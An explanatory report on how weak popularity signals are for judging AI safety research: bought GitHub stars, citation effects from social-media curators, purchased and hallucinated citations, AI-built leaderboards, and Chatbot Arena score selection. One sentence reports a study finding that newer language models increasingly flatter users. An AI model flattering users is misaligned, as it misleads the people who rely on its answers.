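An experiment avoids most of these problems. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) chose 100 packages at random from 622 newly listed in Python's official index in April 2023. They asked people they knew to star all 100, and bought another 50 stars each for 25 of them. The bought stars all came from accounts created around the same date, about three weeks earlier. Compared with the packages that weren't chosen, the typical chosen package gained 20 more stars if no stars were bought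 for it and 69 more if they were.

In a preprint, Shen and Sood (2026) found that the bought stars had no detectable effect on downloads through October, and no effect on copies of the code, proposed changes or reported problems. They also found no sign that the bought stars attracted more real ones. In a second experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times, but this didn't lead other people to download them more.

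This seems to conflict with the survey in which most developers said they look at stars. Perhaps developers also check the code, or perhaps few people saw these new packages. The number of stars bought was also small, and Shen and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect from campaigns on the scale that sellers offer. With only 25 packages in the group that got bought stars, they could easily have missed a gain as small as the one in the regression.

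Developers also have a reason to be careful that other readers lack, since a bad package will break their software. An investor or grant evaluator who glances at a star count may not learn for years that it was misleading, and neither study measured the effect on such readers. Shen and colleagues also worry about AI coding agents, which often choose and install packages with little human oversight.

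### What honest stars say about use

Stars would be a weak guide to whether people use the code even if nobody bought them. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) compares a project's stars with its dependents, the other projects that rely on it. Across 2,025 science repositories with at least one dependent, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.40). The machine-learning library PyTorch has many of both, but a cryptography library from Cloudflare had 9,459 dependents and only 150 stars.

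Stars also track adoption only loosely among tools for building AI agents. In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) counted the code contributors per 1,000 stars for 15 of these projects. AutoGPT, an early agent that went viral, gained 111,967 stars in April 2023 alone but has only about 9 contributors per 1,000 stars. LangChain, which grew steadily for years, has 41. The ratio is only a rough measure of adoption, since someone can use a tool every day without changing its code.

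Stars carry some information. *Launch-Day Diffusion* (2025) cites work by Borges and colleagues in which projects with more stars tended to have better documentation, more regular maintenance and more active communities. However, the small audit by Chu and colleagues found no significant link between stars and maintenance. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) probably gives the fairest reading. It treats stars as a sign of visibility and interest, and calls their correlation with reuse or scientific results weak.

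### Measurements after 2024, and GitHub's response

The data from He and colleagues end in December 2024, and no later study has covered all of GitHub in the same way. Zhang and colleagues have data up to March 2026, but only for the 15 agent projects. They flagged a star as anomalous if it met at least two of three conditions: the account was at most a week old, its profile was empty, and the repository gained at least 50 stars within the same hour.

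Three of the 15 projects had more than 5% of their stars flagged: Langflow (27.7%), AutoGPT (16.8%) and OpenAI's agent toolkit (5.9%). Zhang and colleagues stress that this does not prove that anyone bought stars. A viral project attracts many new users at once, and about 61% of AutoGPT's stars arrived in hours of heavy activity during a wave of public excitement. Langflow's pattern is harder to explain that way, because its busiest hour brought only 117 stars and most of its flagged stars came from accounts created the same day. News about the takeover of its parent company may have drawn in new users, and Zhang and colleagues leave the question open.

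Recent reports show that criminals still use fake stars, but not whether the practice has grown. *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, June 2026) describes a cryptocurrency-stealing program disguised by fake stars and AI-narrated videos. *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* ("A new malicious repository every 30 seconds"; Antipov, December 2026) describes a campaign that involved hundreds of thousands of stars and targeted gamers on GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending*, a guide from the small website InsiderLLM, describes nine new accounts that posted fake installers for well-known AI tools within two hours in November.

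GitHub removes malicious repositories when people report them. All 130 phishing repositories that He and colleagues reported were gone by August 2025. GitHub also removes fake stars from some repositories, but not reliably. One repository in the study looked like a machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware, and it still had 175 of its 197 suspected fake stars about a year later. According to Techzine, GitHub did not immediately answer when the news site BleepingComputer asked how it was fighting fake stars.

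Outsiders have lost much of the data they would need to check whether stars were bought. GH Archive, the record that StarScout searches, has missed most stars since mid-2025, according to ClickHouse's *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About GitHub*. GitHub announced in *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views* (2026) that only a repository's administrators and collaborators would be able to see who had starred it. It said spammers had been using the lists to collect people's details.

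*GitHub Has Restricted Access to Star Data* (Tianzhou, 2026) explained that the change also broke the star growth charts that many projects display. In September, GitHub restored part of the data through a new service that gives the number of stars over time but not the names of the accounts. Outsiders can therefore see a sudden jump, but they can't tell whether the accounts behind it were new, empty or acting together, which is the information StarScout relies on. One independent archive, gitwal, still recorded who starred what as of September 2026, but it covers only 43% of the hours since 2013.

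### Traces that are harder to fake

Shen and colleagues draw on the standard idea from economics that a signal is informative to the extent that it is hard to produce without the quality it is supposed to show. Stars fail this test because they sell for ten cents each. Forks, which are users' own copies of a repository, do little better. In about 7% of the accounts that took part in campaigns, forks made up over 40% of the activity, and He and colleagues think these accounts belong to sellers who offer both stars and forks.

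The same accounts rarely reported problems, proposed changes or commented, and more than three-quarters of them did almost nothing except give stars. Those other activities take more work, because a useful problem report has to describe something that happens when the code runs. A repository with 800 stars and no questions from users is therefore suspicious if its owner presents it as a popular tool, but less so if it only holds the data for a paper.

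Contributors are another useful signal. Kaushik and Chahal (2026), in *Social Popularity of GitHub Projects*, followed more than 73,000 repositories and found that contributors mattered most for whether a project stayed active. Very popular projects had a greater risk of inactivity, though having more contributors offset some of that risk.

People also fake other signs of activity on GitHub. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) documents 392 cases of abuse on the site since 2020, including false contributors, automatic updates that make an abandoned project look maintained, and invented statistics on profile pages. AI tools also make it easier to write plausible code changes and comments. Reading and understanding a few changes is therefore a better way to judge a project than counting its contributors.

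Dependents are harder to fake convincingly than stars, because other people have to build their own work on the code. Among the packages linked to fake-star campaigns, 70% had no other package depending on them. But the study by He and colleagues gives no comparison figure for ordinary packages, and in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* only 11% of the science repositories had any dependents. In safety research, most code accompanies a single paper, so a lack of dependents is very weak evidence against a repository. A better sign of quality is that another research group ran the code and published the results.

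A funder who wants to use star counts can start with their daily history. A sharp rise should have a visible cause, such as a conference talk, a new release or a post by someone with many followers. If it doesn't, the funder can ask the applicant for the list of accounts that gave the stars, which the repository's administrators can still see.

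## Citations and what raises them

A research group that runs another group's code and publishes the results will normally cite the original paper, so citation counts reflect some of the serious use that stars miss. Citation counts can also rise for reasons that have little to do with quality, such as a post from a popular social media account.

### The case for citations

A researcher who cites a paper has to write another paper and put their own name on it, while starring a repository takes one click. Most people who write such papers know something about the field. The citing papers are also public, so a reader who doubts a citation count can look up what their authors wrote about the work. Outsiders can no longer check stars this way.

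A hundred citations also reflect about 100 separate decisions, whose errors should partly cancel out. Suppose that each citation is a judgment of the paper's quality, that all *n* judgments are equally reliable, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

fully independent judgments. If ρ is 0, 100 citations are worth 100 judgments. If ρ is 0.2, they are worth 100 / 20.8, or about five.

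Errors become correlated when researchers copy references from each other or find papers through the same few channels. For several years, two accounts on X (formerly Twitter) were an important channel in machine learning.

### Two accounts and 8,000 papers

*Position* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) studied over 8,000 papers that AK and Aran Komatsuzaki shared on X between December 2018 and October 2023. Theirs were the only two accounts the team found that regularly posted new preprints to a large audience and did not mainly promote their owners' work. The accounts shared half of the papers within a day of their release.

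A simple comparison with all other papers would be misleading, because the two curators might favor famous authors or fashionable topics. The team therefore paired each paper with a similar one that neither account had shared. They matched the pairs on nine characteristics:

- the year of publication, the venue, and whether the paper was free to read
- the number of authors
- the first author's h-index and total citations
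- the highest h-index and the highest citation total among all the authors
- the topic

The two papers in each pair had to match exactly on year, venue and whether they were free to read. They only had to fall into the same band for number of authors and the four measures of prominence. To compare topics, the team used a program that turns a title and abstract into a list of numbers, which are similar for papers on similar subjects. An algorithm then chose the pairs that made the topics as similar as possible overall.

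The team found comparison papers for 6,890 of the papers AK shared and 955 of those Komatsuzaki shared. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their comparison papers, and those Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, against 12. The paper's abstract reports a two- to threefold difference, but the ratios are 1.7 for AK, who shared most of the papers, and 2.6 for Komatsuzaki.

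### Did the posts cause the citations?

The curators may have picked papers that were better in ways the nine characteristics don't capture. Weissburg and colleagues tested this with peer-review scores and found no significant difference between the shared papers and the papers they were paired with, but scores were available for only 939 of the 7,222 pairs (13%).

They then used the scores to adjust their estimate. They called a paper "highly cited" if its citations were above some threshold and "highly rated" if its review score was above another. The estimated effect of sharing is

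(share highly cited − share highly rated, among shared papers) − (share highly cited − share highly rated, among their partners).

The formula subtracts any gap in review scores, on the assumption that a post on X can't change those scores and the gap must therefore reflect quality or something similar. Suppose 60% of shared papers are highly cited and 52% are highly rated, compared with 41% and 49% of their partners. The estimated effect is (60 − 52) − (41 − 49) = 16 percentage points, which is the 19-point gap in citations minus the 3-point gap in scores.

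Before the adjustment, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half by citations, 16 points more likely to be in the top quarter, and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. All three effects were smaller after the adjustment but remained statistically significant.

In relative terms, sharing matters more for the most cited papers, although Weissburg and colleagues conclude that it matters less. Shared papers led their matched partners by 19 percentage points in reaching the top half by citations and by 9 points in reaching the top tenth. If the thresholds were set on both groups together, about 59.5% of shared papers and 40.5% of their partners would have reached the top half, a ratio of 1.5. The figures for the top tenth would be 14.5% and 5.5%, a ratio of 2.6. The difference at the top is important because people who use citations to pick out the best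 work mostly look there.

The adjustment works only if whatever attracts the curators raises review scores as much as it raises citations, and often it won't. For example, a team might release a model with their paper that anyone can download. This would raise the paper's review scores only a little, but it could bring hundreds of citations from people who use the model. A curator would probably share the paper because of the model too, and the formula would attribute most of the citations to the curator's post.

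Another problem is that the pairs match on year of publication but not on the date each paper first appeared online. The shared papers were all available early as preprints, while some of their partners may have appeared only with the conference proceedings and had less time to collect citations. The authors' prominence is a less likely explanation, because the team got similar results with narrower bands of prominence.

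The difference between the two accounts is also some evidence of selection. Komatsuzaki shared about a seventh as many papers as AK, and those papers had a larger citation lead over the papers they were matched with. Komatsuzaki may have been choosier and picked better papers. But posts in a less crowded feed may get more attention, and AK also shared 65% of Komatsuzaki's papers, so many of them reached both audiences.

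Weissburg and colleagues cite two randomized trials, by Tonia and colleagues (2016) and Branch and colleagues (2023), that found no significant effect of tweets on citations. Both trials were in other fields and used accounts with far fewer followers. A curator could settle the question here with a similar trial, by listing the papers worth sharing and posting a random half of them. Until then, it is reasonable to think that the posts brought some citations, since researchers have to know about a paper to cite it, but fewer than the gap between the medians suggests.

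### Is this kind of curation useful?

Many conference papers are out of date by the time the conference takes place. Weissburg and colleagues compare curators to journalists, who make new ideas easier to find.

The team does not accuse either curator of bias, but it wants curators to share papers from a wide range of topics, authors and institutions. From 2018 to 2021, both accounts mostly posted papers from American institutions, while the American share of AI preprints and similar publications fell slightly. About 80% of the first authors whose gender the team could identify were men, compared with 77% of recent computing PhD graduates in the United States.

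The argument is a good one for readers, who save time. But it makes citation counts less reliable, because many of the researchers who cite the paper will have found it through the same post, and their decisions to cite it are less independent than they look.

The study covers X only up to October 2023, so its ratios are not a reliable guide to papers from 2026. Automated lists now also help researchers find papers, and many researchers ask language models what to read.

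### What a citation can mean

A citation count adds together citations made for different reasons. The citing authors may have used the work as a tool, for example by running its code or training a model on its dataset, or as a baseline against which they measured their own method. Many citations only give background, as when a paper is one of six cited after a sentence such as "language models can be misused". Some authors cite a paper to report that it is wrong.

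For a defense, these differences can turn the signal upside down. Suppose that a team publishes a filter for harmful requests and reports an attack success rate of 2%. A year later, another group gets past it 90% of the time. The filter is now well known and easy to beat. Authors of new defenses compare their methods with it because they will come out ahead, and authors of new attacks use it to show that their attacks work. Its citations might look like this:

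| What the citing authors did | First year | Next two years |
|---|---|---|
| Used the filter to protect their own system | 6 | 2 |
| Compared a new method with it | 4 | 45 |
| Mentioned it as background | 15 | 40 |
| Reported that it fails | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 25 | 100 |

The filter gets 25 citations before it fails and 100 after. Its total of 125 makes it look much more successful than a rival with 40 citations that nobody has managed to break.

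Using the results of large replication projects in psychology, economics and the social sciences, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) concluded that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than papers that held up. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) describes theirs as the only earlier study of the question. The result may not carry over to machine learning, where people who try to build on a method that doesn't work can find out within days.

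Measuring this for safety defenses would require collecting the papers that cited defenses after outsiders had broken them, and sorting the citations by meaning. Comparing citation totals from before and after the break would not be enough, as the example shows.

A paper also keeps its citations when its correct finding goes out of date. In November 2026, Vladimir Gubailovsky's article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more") described a Stanford study of 50 widely cited findings about how language models behave. The researchers gave the original prompts to twenty models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviors had practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after they were first described.

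### Bought citations

People can buy citations, although it takes more work than buying stars. The best evidence comes from *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The team first asked faculty at ten top universities how they judge job candidates. They emailed more than 30,000 people and only 574 replied, so the respondents may not be typical. Most respondents said they consider citations, and over 60% of those get the numbers mainly from Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work.

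The researchers then invented a scientist at an invented university. They had ChatGPT write 20 articles on fake news that cited only each other and the scientist's other works, and uploaded them to three paper-hosting sites. Google Scholar soon listed the scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and as its 36th most cited person in the field of "Fake News". Twenty papers that each cite the other 19 are enough to produce both the citation count and the h-index. One site deleted the articles after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations.

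Next, the team contacted a company that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster" and bought 50 citations for the same author. The citations came from five papers, four of them in one special issue of a journal that mainly covers chemistry. Two of the papers cited none of their listed references in the main text, and the other three each left at least 69% of theirs uncited there.

Fifty more citations would more than double the count of an average benchmark paper in the audit by Chu and colleagues. But Ibrahim and colleagues did not look at safety research separately, so their study doesn't show whether any safety researchers have bought citations.

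Their data suggest ways to spot purchased citations. Sellers tend to pack many citations of one customer into each paper, so the team proposed a *citation concentration index*, which is the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite the scientist at least *n* times. In a database of over 200 million papers, 99% of scientists scored 12 or less, while five suspicious authors on Google Scholar scored between 23 and 45.

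Some famous scientists also score high, because other researchers' papers often cite many of their papers together. The team therefore multiplied the index by the share of the scientist's citations that came from papers like these. Someone with an index of 40 and a share of 10% gets 40 × 0.1 = 4. No Nobel laureate scored above 2, and four researchers already involved in public scandals all scored above 5. A quicker check is to look the person up in Scopus, a database with stricter standards for the journals it includes. In their peak year, 96% of the suspicious authors' citations were missing from Scopus, compared with 43% for similar authors.

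### Invented references

A newer problem is references to papers that do not exist. Language models often produced these when authors asked for sources, and many authors did not check that the papers were real.

The largest count of invented references comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). Zhao, Wang and colleagues tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real works. Some references failed to match even before language models came into wide use, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team counted only the increase since then. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. On the preprint server arXiv, invented references had reached 0.39% of all references by August of that year.

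Machine-learning conferences have also accepted papers with invented references. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 and published a list of 100 references that its staff had confirmed were invented. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) counts 53 papers containing them, about 1% of those accepted, and classifies 66 of the references as complete inventions.

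*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a higher figure for the same conference, with at least two probably invented references in about one paper in twenty. It counts every probable case that an automated checker found, including real titles with largely wrong author lists, while GPTZero published only confirmed cases. It also reports probably invented references in award-winning papers.

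In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and found hallucinated citations in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At the latest of the conferences, EMNLP 2025, "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" was among the areas with a higher proportion of affected papers. The researchers suggest that new areas like this one struggle to find qualified reviewers.

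Some of the invented papers are about safety. Google Scholar listed a nonexistent study of jailbreaking as a real conference paper, and more than one real paper cited it. Ansari's data included a made-up article on mechanistic interpretability attributed to "Nanda, N.", apparently meaning Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher in that field.

Invented references barely change the citation counts of real papers, since they point to papers that don't exist. The real references that language models suggest probably matter more. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references tend to name prominent researchers, who have 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also tended to be to prominent researchers' work. If language models recommend famous people's work to everyone who asks, they make citing decisions less independent, as a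 popular account on X does, but for many more readers.

Conferences have begun to act against invented citations. The chairs of ACL, a language-processing conference, rejected over 100 papers they had already accepted for 2026 after experts confirmed that the papers cited works that did not exist. Fortune (2026) reported that ICLR has hired GPTZero to check its submissions. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each. The problem may also shrink on its own, because the newest models hardly ever invent references, according to Gubailovsky.

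Researchers disagree about how far an invented reference should discredit the rest of a paper. The ACL chairs hold that it compromises the whole document. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties, because an author may have copied a faulty entry from a database in good faith. They give the example of a 2019 OpenAI paper on how AI systems can learn by trial and error without doing anything dangerous. Hundreds of later papers cite it with the same wrong identification number, presumably because many of their authors copied the entry.

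*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* quotes a colleague of its author who thinks such references "are very much typos" and don't affect a paper's conclusions. If that is right, the citing paper didn't need those citations, and a real paper cited in the same spot would have gained a citation for equally little reason.

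## Papers with Code and the automated paper lists that followed it

From 2018 to 2025, many people in machine learning found papers through Papers with Code, a free website that linked papers to code repositories and listed the top scores on each benchmark. On the sites that have replaced it, AI does much of the work that volunteers used to do.

### What the site did and how it closed

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers with Code in 2018, and Facebook (now Meta) bought it in December 2019. It then had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, according to a guide from Coursera, an online course provider. Anyone could add a link or a score, including people with no connection to the paper. The team also automated part of this work early on. Kardas, Czapla and colleagues (2020) presented AxCell, a program that extracts results from the tables in papers, and judged it good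 enough for semi-automated use.

When Papers with Code joined Facebook, its team said it would remain a "neutral, open and free resource" (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026, *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*). Meta shut it down around July 24, 2025. According to CSPaper, a computer-science website, many researchers had no warning and found out when their bookmarks opened GitHub instead. The old address now leads to Hugging Face's Trending Papers page, according to *A Guide to Hugging Face's Papers Page*.

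López-Moreno and colleagues write that some of the lost information cannot be fully recovered, including old benchmark tables and links to independent versions of the code. This may be too pessimistic, because Coursera's guide describes two public archives that still hold papers, code links and score tables, though neither is updated any longer. The closure also makes it harder to repeat the audit of safety benchmarks by Chu and colleagues, who found the repositories through Papers with Code and knew of no other systematic tool for finding them. Anyone auditing the newer tests of AI agents will need another way to match papers with code.

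### What replaced it

Trending Papers helps people discover new work, but it did not replace the Papers with Code leaderboards. López-Moreno and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's own leaderboards included only models publicly available on its site, whereas Papers with Code accepted results from anywhere. A team that tested its defense on a closed commercial model therefore could not list the result on Hugging Face.

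Several smaller sites tried to replace Papers with Code. One of them, Wizwand, started from the old Papers with Code data. In February 2026 it began using a language model to decide whether two results are similar enough to share a leaderboard.

In May 2026, Niels Rogge of Hugging Face's open-source team launched a new site under the Papers with Code name. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and the default page orders papers by how fast their code is gaining GitHub stars. Rogge said at the launch that he was checking the results himself and had so far covered only high-impact papers. A week later, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels Rogge, 2026) reported about 3,000 scores. Anyone could submit a paper, and AI would add its topic tags, code repository and scores.

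The site has grown much larger since then. Rogge's *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* describes a search index of more than 110,000 papers, updated hourly. In November, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) called it the best-known leaderboard site in the field.

One person can't check every score on a site of that size. If comparing a score with the original paper takes two minutes, the first 3,000 scores would take 100 hours. If each of 110,000 papers had five scores, checking them would take more than 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. Rogge's launch posts don't include an error rate, so the best evidence of such systems' accuracy comes from similar projects.

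### Finding the papers

The first step in building an automated list is selecting the papers. Ritzert's leaderboard covers graph machine learning, which deals with data about connections, such as the bonds in a molecule. His system starts from a few known papers, follows their citations in both directions, and filters the results by keyword. It then uses a language model to classify each paper as relevant or not from its title and abstract. Ritzert checked 30 of these classifications by hand and agreed with all of them, although that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. The system also misses the roughly one in five papers at the main conferences that have no version on arXiv.

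Hugging Face relies more on its users. Its site automatically indexes a paper when someone mentions it in the description of a model or dataset, according to a guide on skills.sh, so a paper can be indexed without anyone having read it. Daily Papers, the company's selection of new work, includes only papers that someone submits within 14 days of their release, so a paper that readers come to appreciate a month later can no longer be submitted.

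Many people also use GitHub lists of safety research that volunteers maintain by hand. Chu and colleagues used four of these, including Awesome-LLM-Safety and llm-sp, to find the papers they compared with the benchmarks, because keyword searches had returned too many irrelevant results. A GitHub list that a script updates from such searches, with nobody reading the results, would have the same problem.

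The hand-kept lists included all 31 benchmarks in the audit and no others that qualified. But a listing only means that an editor thought the paper was relevant, and editors can list only papers they have heard of. Chu and colleagues therefore describe their findings as applying to high-visibility safety research. The share of papers with public code may be different among unlisted papers.

### Extracting the scores

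Current language models rarely miscopy numbers. Ritzert had six models read the same ten papers and compared the values they extracted. Outside one chemistry dataset with inconsistent units, only 30 of 16,298 comparisons differed by more than rounding. The models had more trouble deciding which rows of a table to include and whether two results measured the same thing.

Ritzert's system first calls a language model once to identify which tables contain results for which datasets. It then makes further calls to extract each dataset's scores, task and scoring rule, and rejects any result whose details don't match the leaderboard. On ten papers that Ritzert had annotated by hand, 99.2% of the results the system extracted were correct (its precision), and it found 63.9% of the results it should have found (its recall).

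The precision figure is less reassuring than it looks, because Ritzert calculated it after removing rows he knew were incompatible with the leaderboard. He says that incompatible results can still end up in the same ranking, and that even people find them hard to spot. The low recall also means that, if the system misses results at random, it has a 36% chance of missing a leaderboard's best score when it processes the paper that reported it. It may still find that score in a later paper, because later papers often repeat the best earlier scores for comparison.

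Results that are not in tables are harder to extract. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) tested AI systems on physics papers whose results are curves. An agent running Claude Fable 5 met the accuracy standard for 52.6% of 272 results, while the same model in a fixed sequence of steps met it for 20.9%. A list of safety papers would have a similar problem with any paper that shows its attack success rates only in a chart.

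A leaderboard can also mislead when all its numbers are correct, because most leaderboards keep only the best results. *MetaLead* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) recorded every result in 43 papers, 3,568 in total. An earlier dataset had kept only 295 results from the same papers, or about 8%. For a defense, the omitted results could include the attacks that worked best against it. Recording every result requires more judgment, because someone has to label which ones belong to each paper's own method. In one paper, the same method is called a baseline in the text but "Ours" in the table.

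Human approval helps, but it doesn't catch every error. A person must approve each result before it appears on the leaderboard for *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic. The team still had to retract two published runs when charts showed scores near zero on one part of the test. A technical failure had apparently caused the low scores, and both models had to be tested again.

Despite these faults, leaderboards can expose a common weakness in papers. Authors usually compare their method with older ones, and they may run the older ones badly. Ritzert found that 67.1% of the papers he analyzed gave at least one method a significantly worse score than another paper had already reported for it. The problem was less common for a group of datasets with a leaderboard maintained by hand, where authors and reviewers could easily look up the best known score. His comparison assumes that methods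 with the same name are the same, which is not always true. Still, when a new defense beats five older ones, a reader has good reason to look up how well the older ones did in other papers.

### What an "official" code label shows

Papers with Code called a repository "official" if the paper's authors had supplied it. The label was usually accurate. Chu and colleagues manually checked 198 links between papers and official repositories and found three errors, or 1.5%. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 4.4%.

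This check covered only existing links. If the site had missed an author's repository, the audit would normally have counted that paper as having no code. Chu and colleagues also think the links may have been so accurate because people at Papers with Code had already checked them. The result therefore can't be assumed to hold for a site where AI adds the links.

The new site also has fewer links to code to find. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences it covers.

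An official label shows who supplied the code, but not that the code reproduces the paper's result or even runs. All the benchmark repositories in the Chu audit were official, and only half of those containing code ran as supplied.

López-Moreno and colleagues distinguish two ways of checking a result. In a *reproduction*, someone else gets the result using at least some of the authors' code, and must also compare the output with the paper's claims. In a *replication*, someone gets the result with code they wrote themselves from the paper's description.

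An unofficial implementation can expose mistakes that rerunning the official code would repeat. Suppose a team trains a filter for harmful requests and accidentally tests it on some of the same requests. Its paper reports an attack success rate of 2%, and anyone who reruns the official code will also get 2%. Someone who builds the filter from the paper's description and keeps the training and test requests separate might get 15%, which would reveal the mistake. Unofficial code can also keep a method usable after its authors stop maintaining their own version.

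Unofficial code has its own risks, though. If it gives a worse result, the paper may be wrong, or the programmer may have misunderstood the method or used different settings. If it gives the same result, it may share the original code's mistakes. This is likely when an AI agent rewrites the original repository, a practice that López-Moreno and colleagues do not count as replication.

López-Moreno and colleagues propose that journals and conference proceedings add a badge to a published paper when outsiders reproduce or replicate its results and reviewers accept their report. Reports of failed attempts would also be useful to readers, but the public list of them, Papers Without Code, does not seem to be widely used. Even a reproduced result may not be worth much. They cite a study of 18 recommendation algorithms from leading conferences in which only 7 could be reproduced, and simple methods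 could beat 6 of those.

### A summary that went out of date

Most paper lists also show an abstract or an AI-written summary. These can become outdated when the authors revise the paper, as happened with the Chu audit.

OpenTrain AI runs an automated index that had 36,686 papers in August 2026 and advertises "reproducibility signals" for them. A copy of its page on the audit from May 1, 2026 has an abstract that Chu and colleagues posted on March 3. They have since rewritten it:

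| Subject | Abstract from March 2026 | Current abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity and code | Neither the paper's influence nor the authors' prominence has a significant correlation with code quality | Adoption correlates with the authors' prominence and with code that runs, but not with coding standards |
| Benchmarks and other papers | Benchmarks have no significant advantage in academic influence | Not mentioned |
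| Effects on safety research | Not mentioned | Some repositories expose harmful content, and repairs may make results impossible to compare |
| Proposed remedy | Prominent researchers should set higher standards | A checklist for benchmark authors |
| Repositories that work as supplied | 39% | 39% |

The first row matters most. A reader of the March abstract would think that citations are unrelated to the state of a paper's code, but according to the current abstract, papers with working code tend to get more citations. The March wording is defensible if "code quality" means only style and maintenance, but few readers would take it that way. Because the percentages did not change, someone who spot-checked the old page's numbers against the new paper would find that they matched and might trust the rest of the page.

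The page gave the date of the abstract but no version number, and it had no reminder to check for a newer version. Below the abstract was a notice that the full analysis was still loading, two months after the paper came out. The page may have been up to date when the copy was made, but anyone who saved or summarized it then would now have the old conclusions. A language model that learns about a paper from an index page can end up with outdated conclusions in the same way.

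A site could prevent this fairly easily by recording which version of a paper it summarized and checking regularly for a new one. Rogge's search system already stores a content hash for each paper, a short code that changes whenever the text does. A site could use the same technique to flag summaries that need rewriting.

### Do rankings create their own popularity?

A site that ranks papers by how fast their code gains stars may help the top papers gain even more, because more people see those papers and some of them star the code.

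The size of this effect depends on how many new stars each star brings. Suppose that a repository gains *b* stars a day from people who found it elsewhere, and that each star today leads to *g* extra stars tomorrow by improving the paper's position. Then

stars tomorrow = *b* + *g* × stars today.

If *g* is below 1, the daily number of stars settles at *b* / (1 − *g*). With *b* = 10 and *g* = 0.5, that is 20 stars a day. An equally appealing paper that the site doesn't list would stay at 10. If *g* were 1 or more, the daily number would keep growing until the site ran out of interested readers.

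Nobody appears to have measured *g*. The first link in the loop, from stars to position, exists by design, but we don't know how many readers a high position brings or how many of them star the code. The nearest evidence comes from X, where papers shared by two popular accounts got more citations than similar papers, probably partly because of the posts. In the Chu audit, stars and citations tended to rise together, but this doesn't show that either caused the other.

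One experiment offers evidence against this loop. If *g* were 0.5, 50 bought stars would bring in 50 real ones over the following days. Shen and colleagues bought batches of 50 stars for new software packages and found no sign of this. But the packages were not on a list that ranked them by star growth, so the loop may not have been able to start.

Attention on GitHub is uneven. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability* found that the top 20% of conference papers' repositories received 81.5% of all acknowledgements. A strong loop would produce this pattern, but so would large differences in how useful the code is.

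Ranking papers by how quickly they gain stars, rather than by total stars, lets new papers compete with famous ones and moves old favorites down once interest fades. It also makes the list easier to manipulate with a small batch of bought stars. CodeSOTA's *Trending papers, with their scores* instead puts the newest papers first and, according to the site, leaves out any paper without a reproduced score.

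Some lists are built from other lists, which could strengthen the loop. *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026) automatically selects papers using Hugging Face's trending data and gives each one a score that seems to depend heavily on linked models. The paper with the most upvotes, 254, scored only 0.388, while one with 196 upvotes and ten linked models scored 0.673. Someone who sees a paper on both lists may think two sources recommended it independently, even though *AI Trends* took its data from Hugging Face.

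The operator of a ranking could measure how much a paper's position affects its star count by randomly swapping neighboring papers for some visitors and counting the stars each position brings. Until someone does this, a funder should treat a fast-rising star count and a high place on a list that uses star growth as a single signal, because the site calculates the ranking from that growth.

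## Chatbot Arena: choosing which score to publish

A company can raise its rank on a leaderboard by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from AI models, is an unusually well-documented case. It ranks models by general preference, not safety, but safety leaderboards can go wrong in the same way.

Researchers at UC Berkeley started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), visitors have submitted more than 10 million comparisons, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the rankings when they launch a model.

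### From votes to a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names. Only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that mostly meets strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model *i* a strength π_i and assumes that

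probability that *i* beats *j* = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

A model with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 three times in four. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points on a scale like the one used in chess. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, a lead of 100 means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 means winning 51.4% of the time. Ten points can change a model's rank, but few users would notice the difference.

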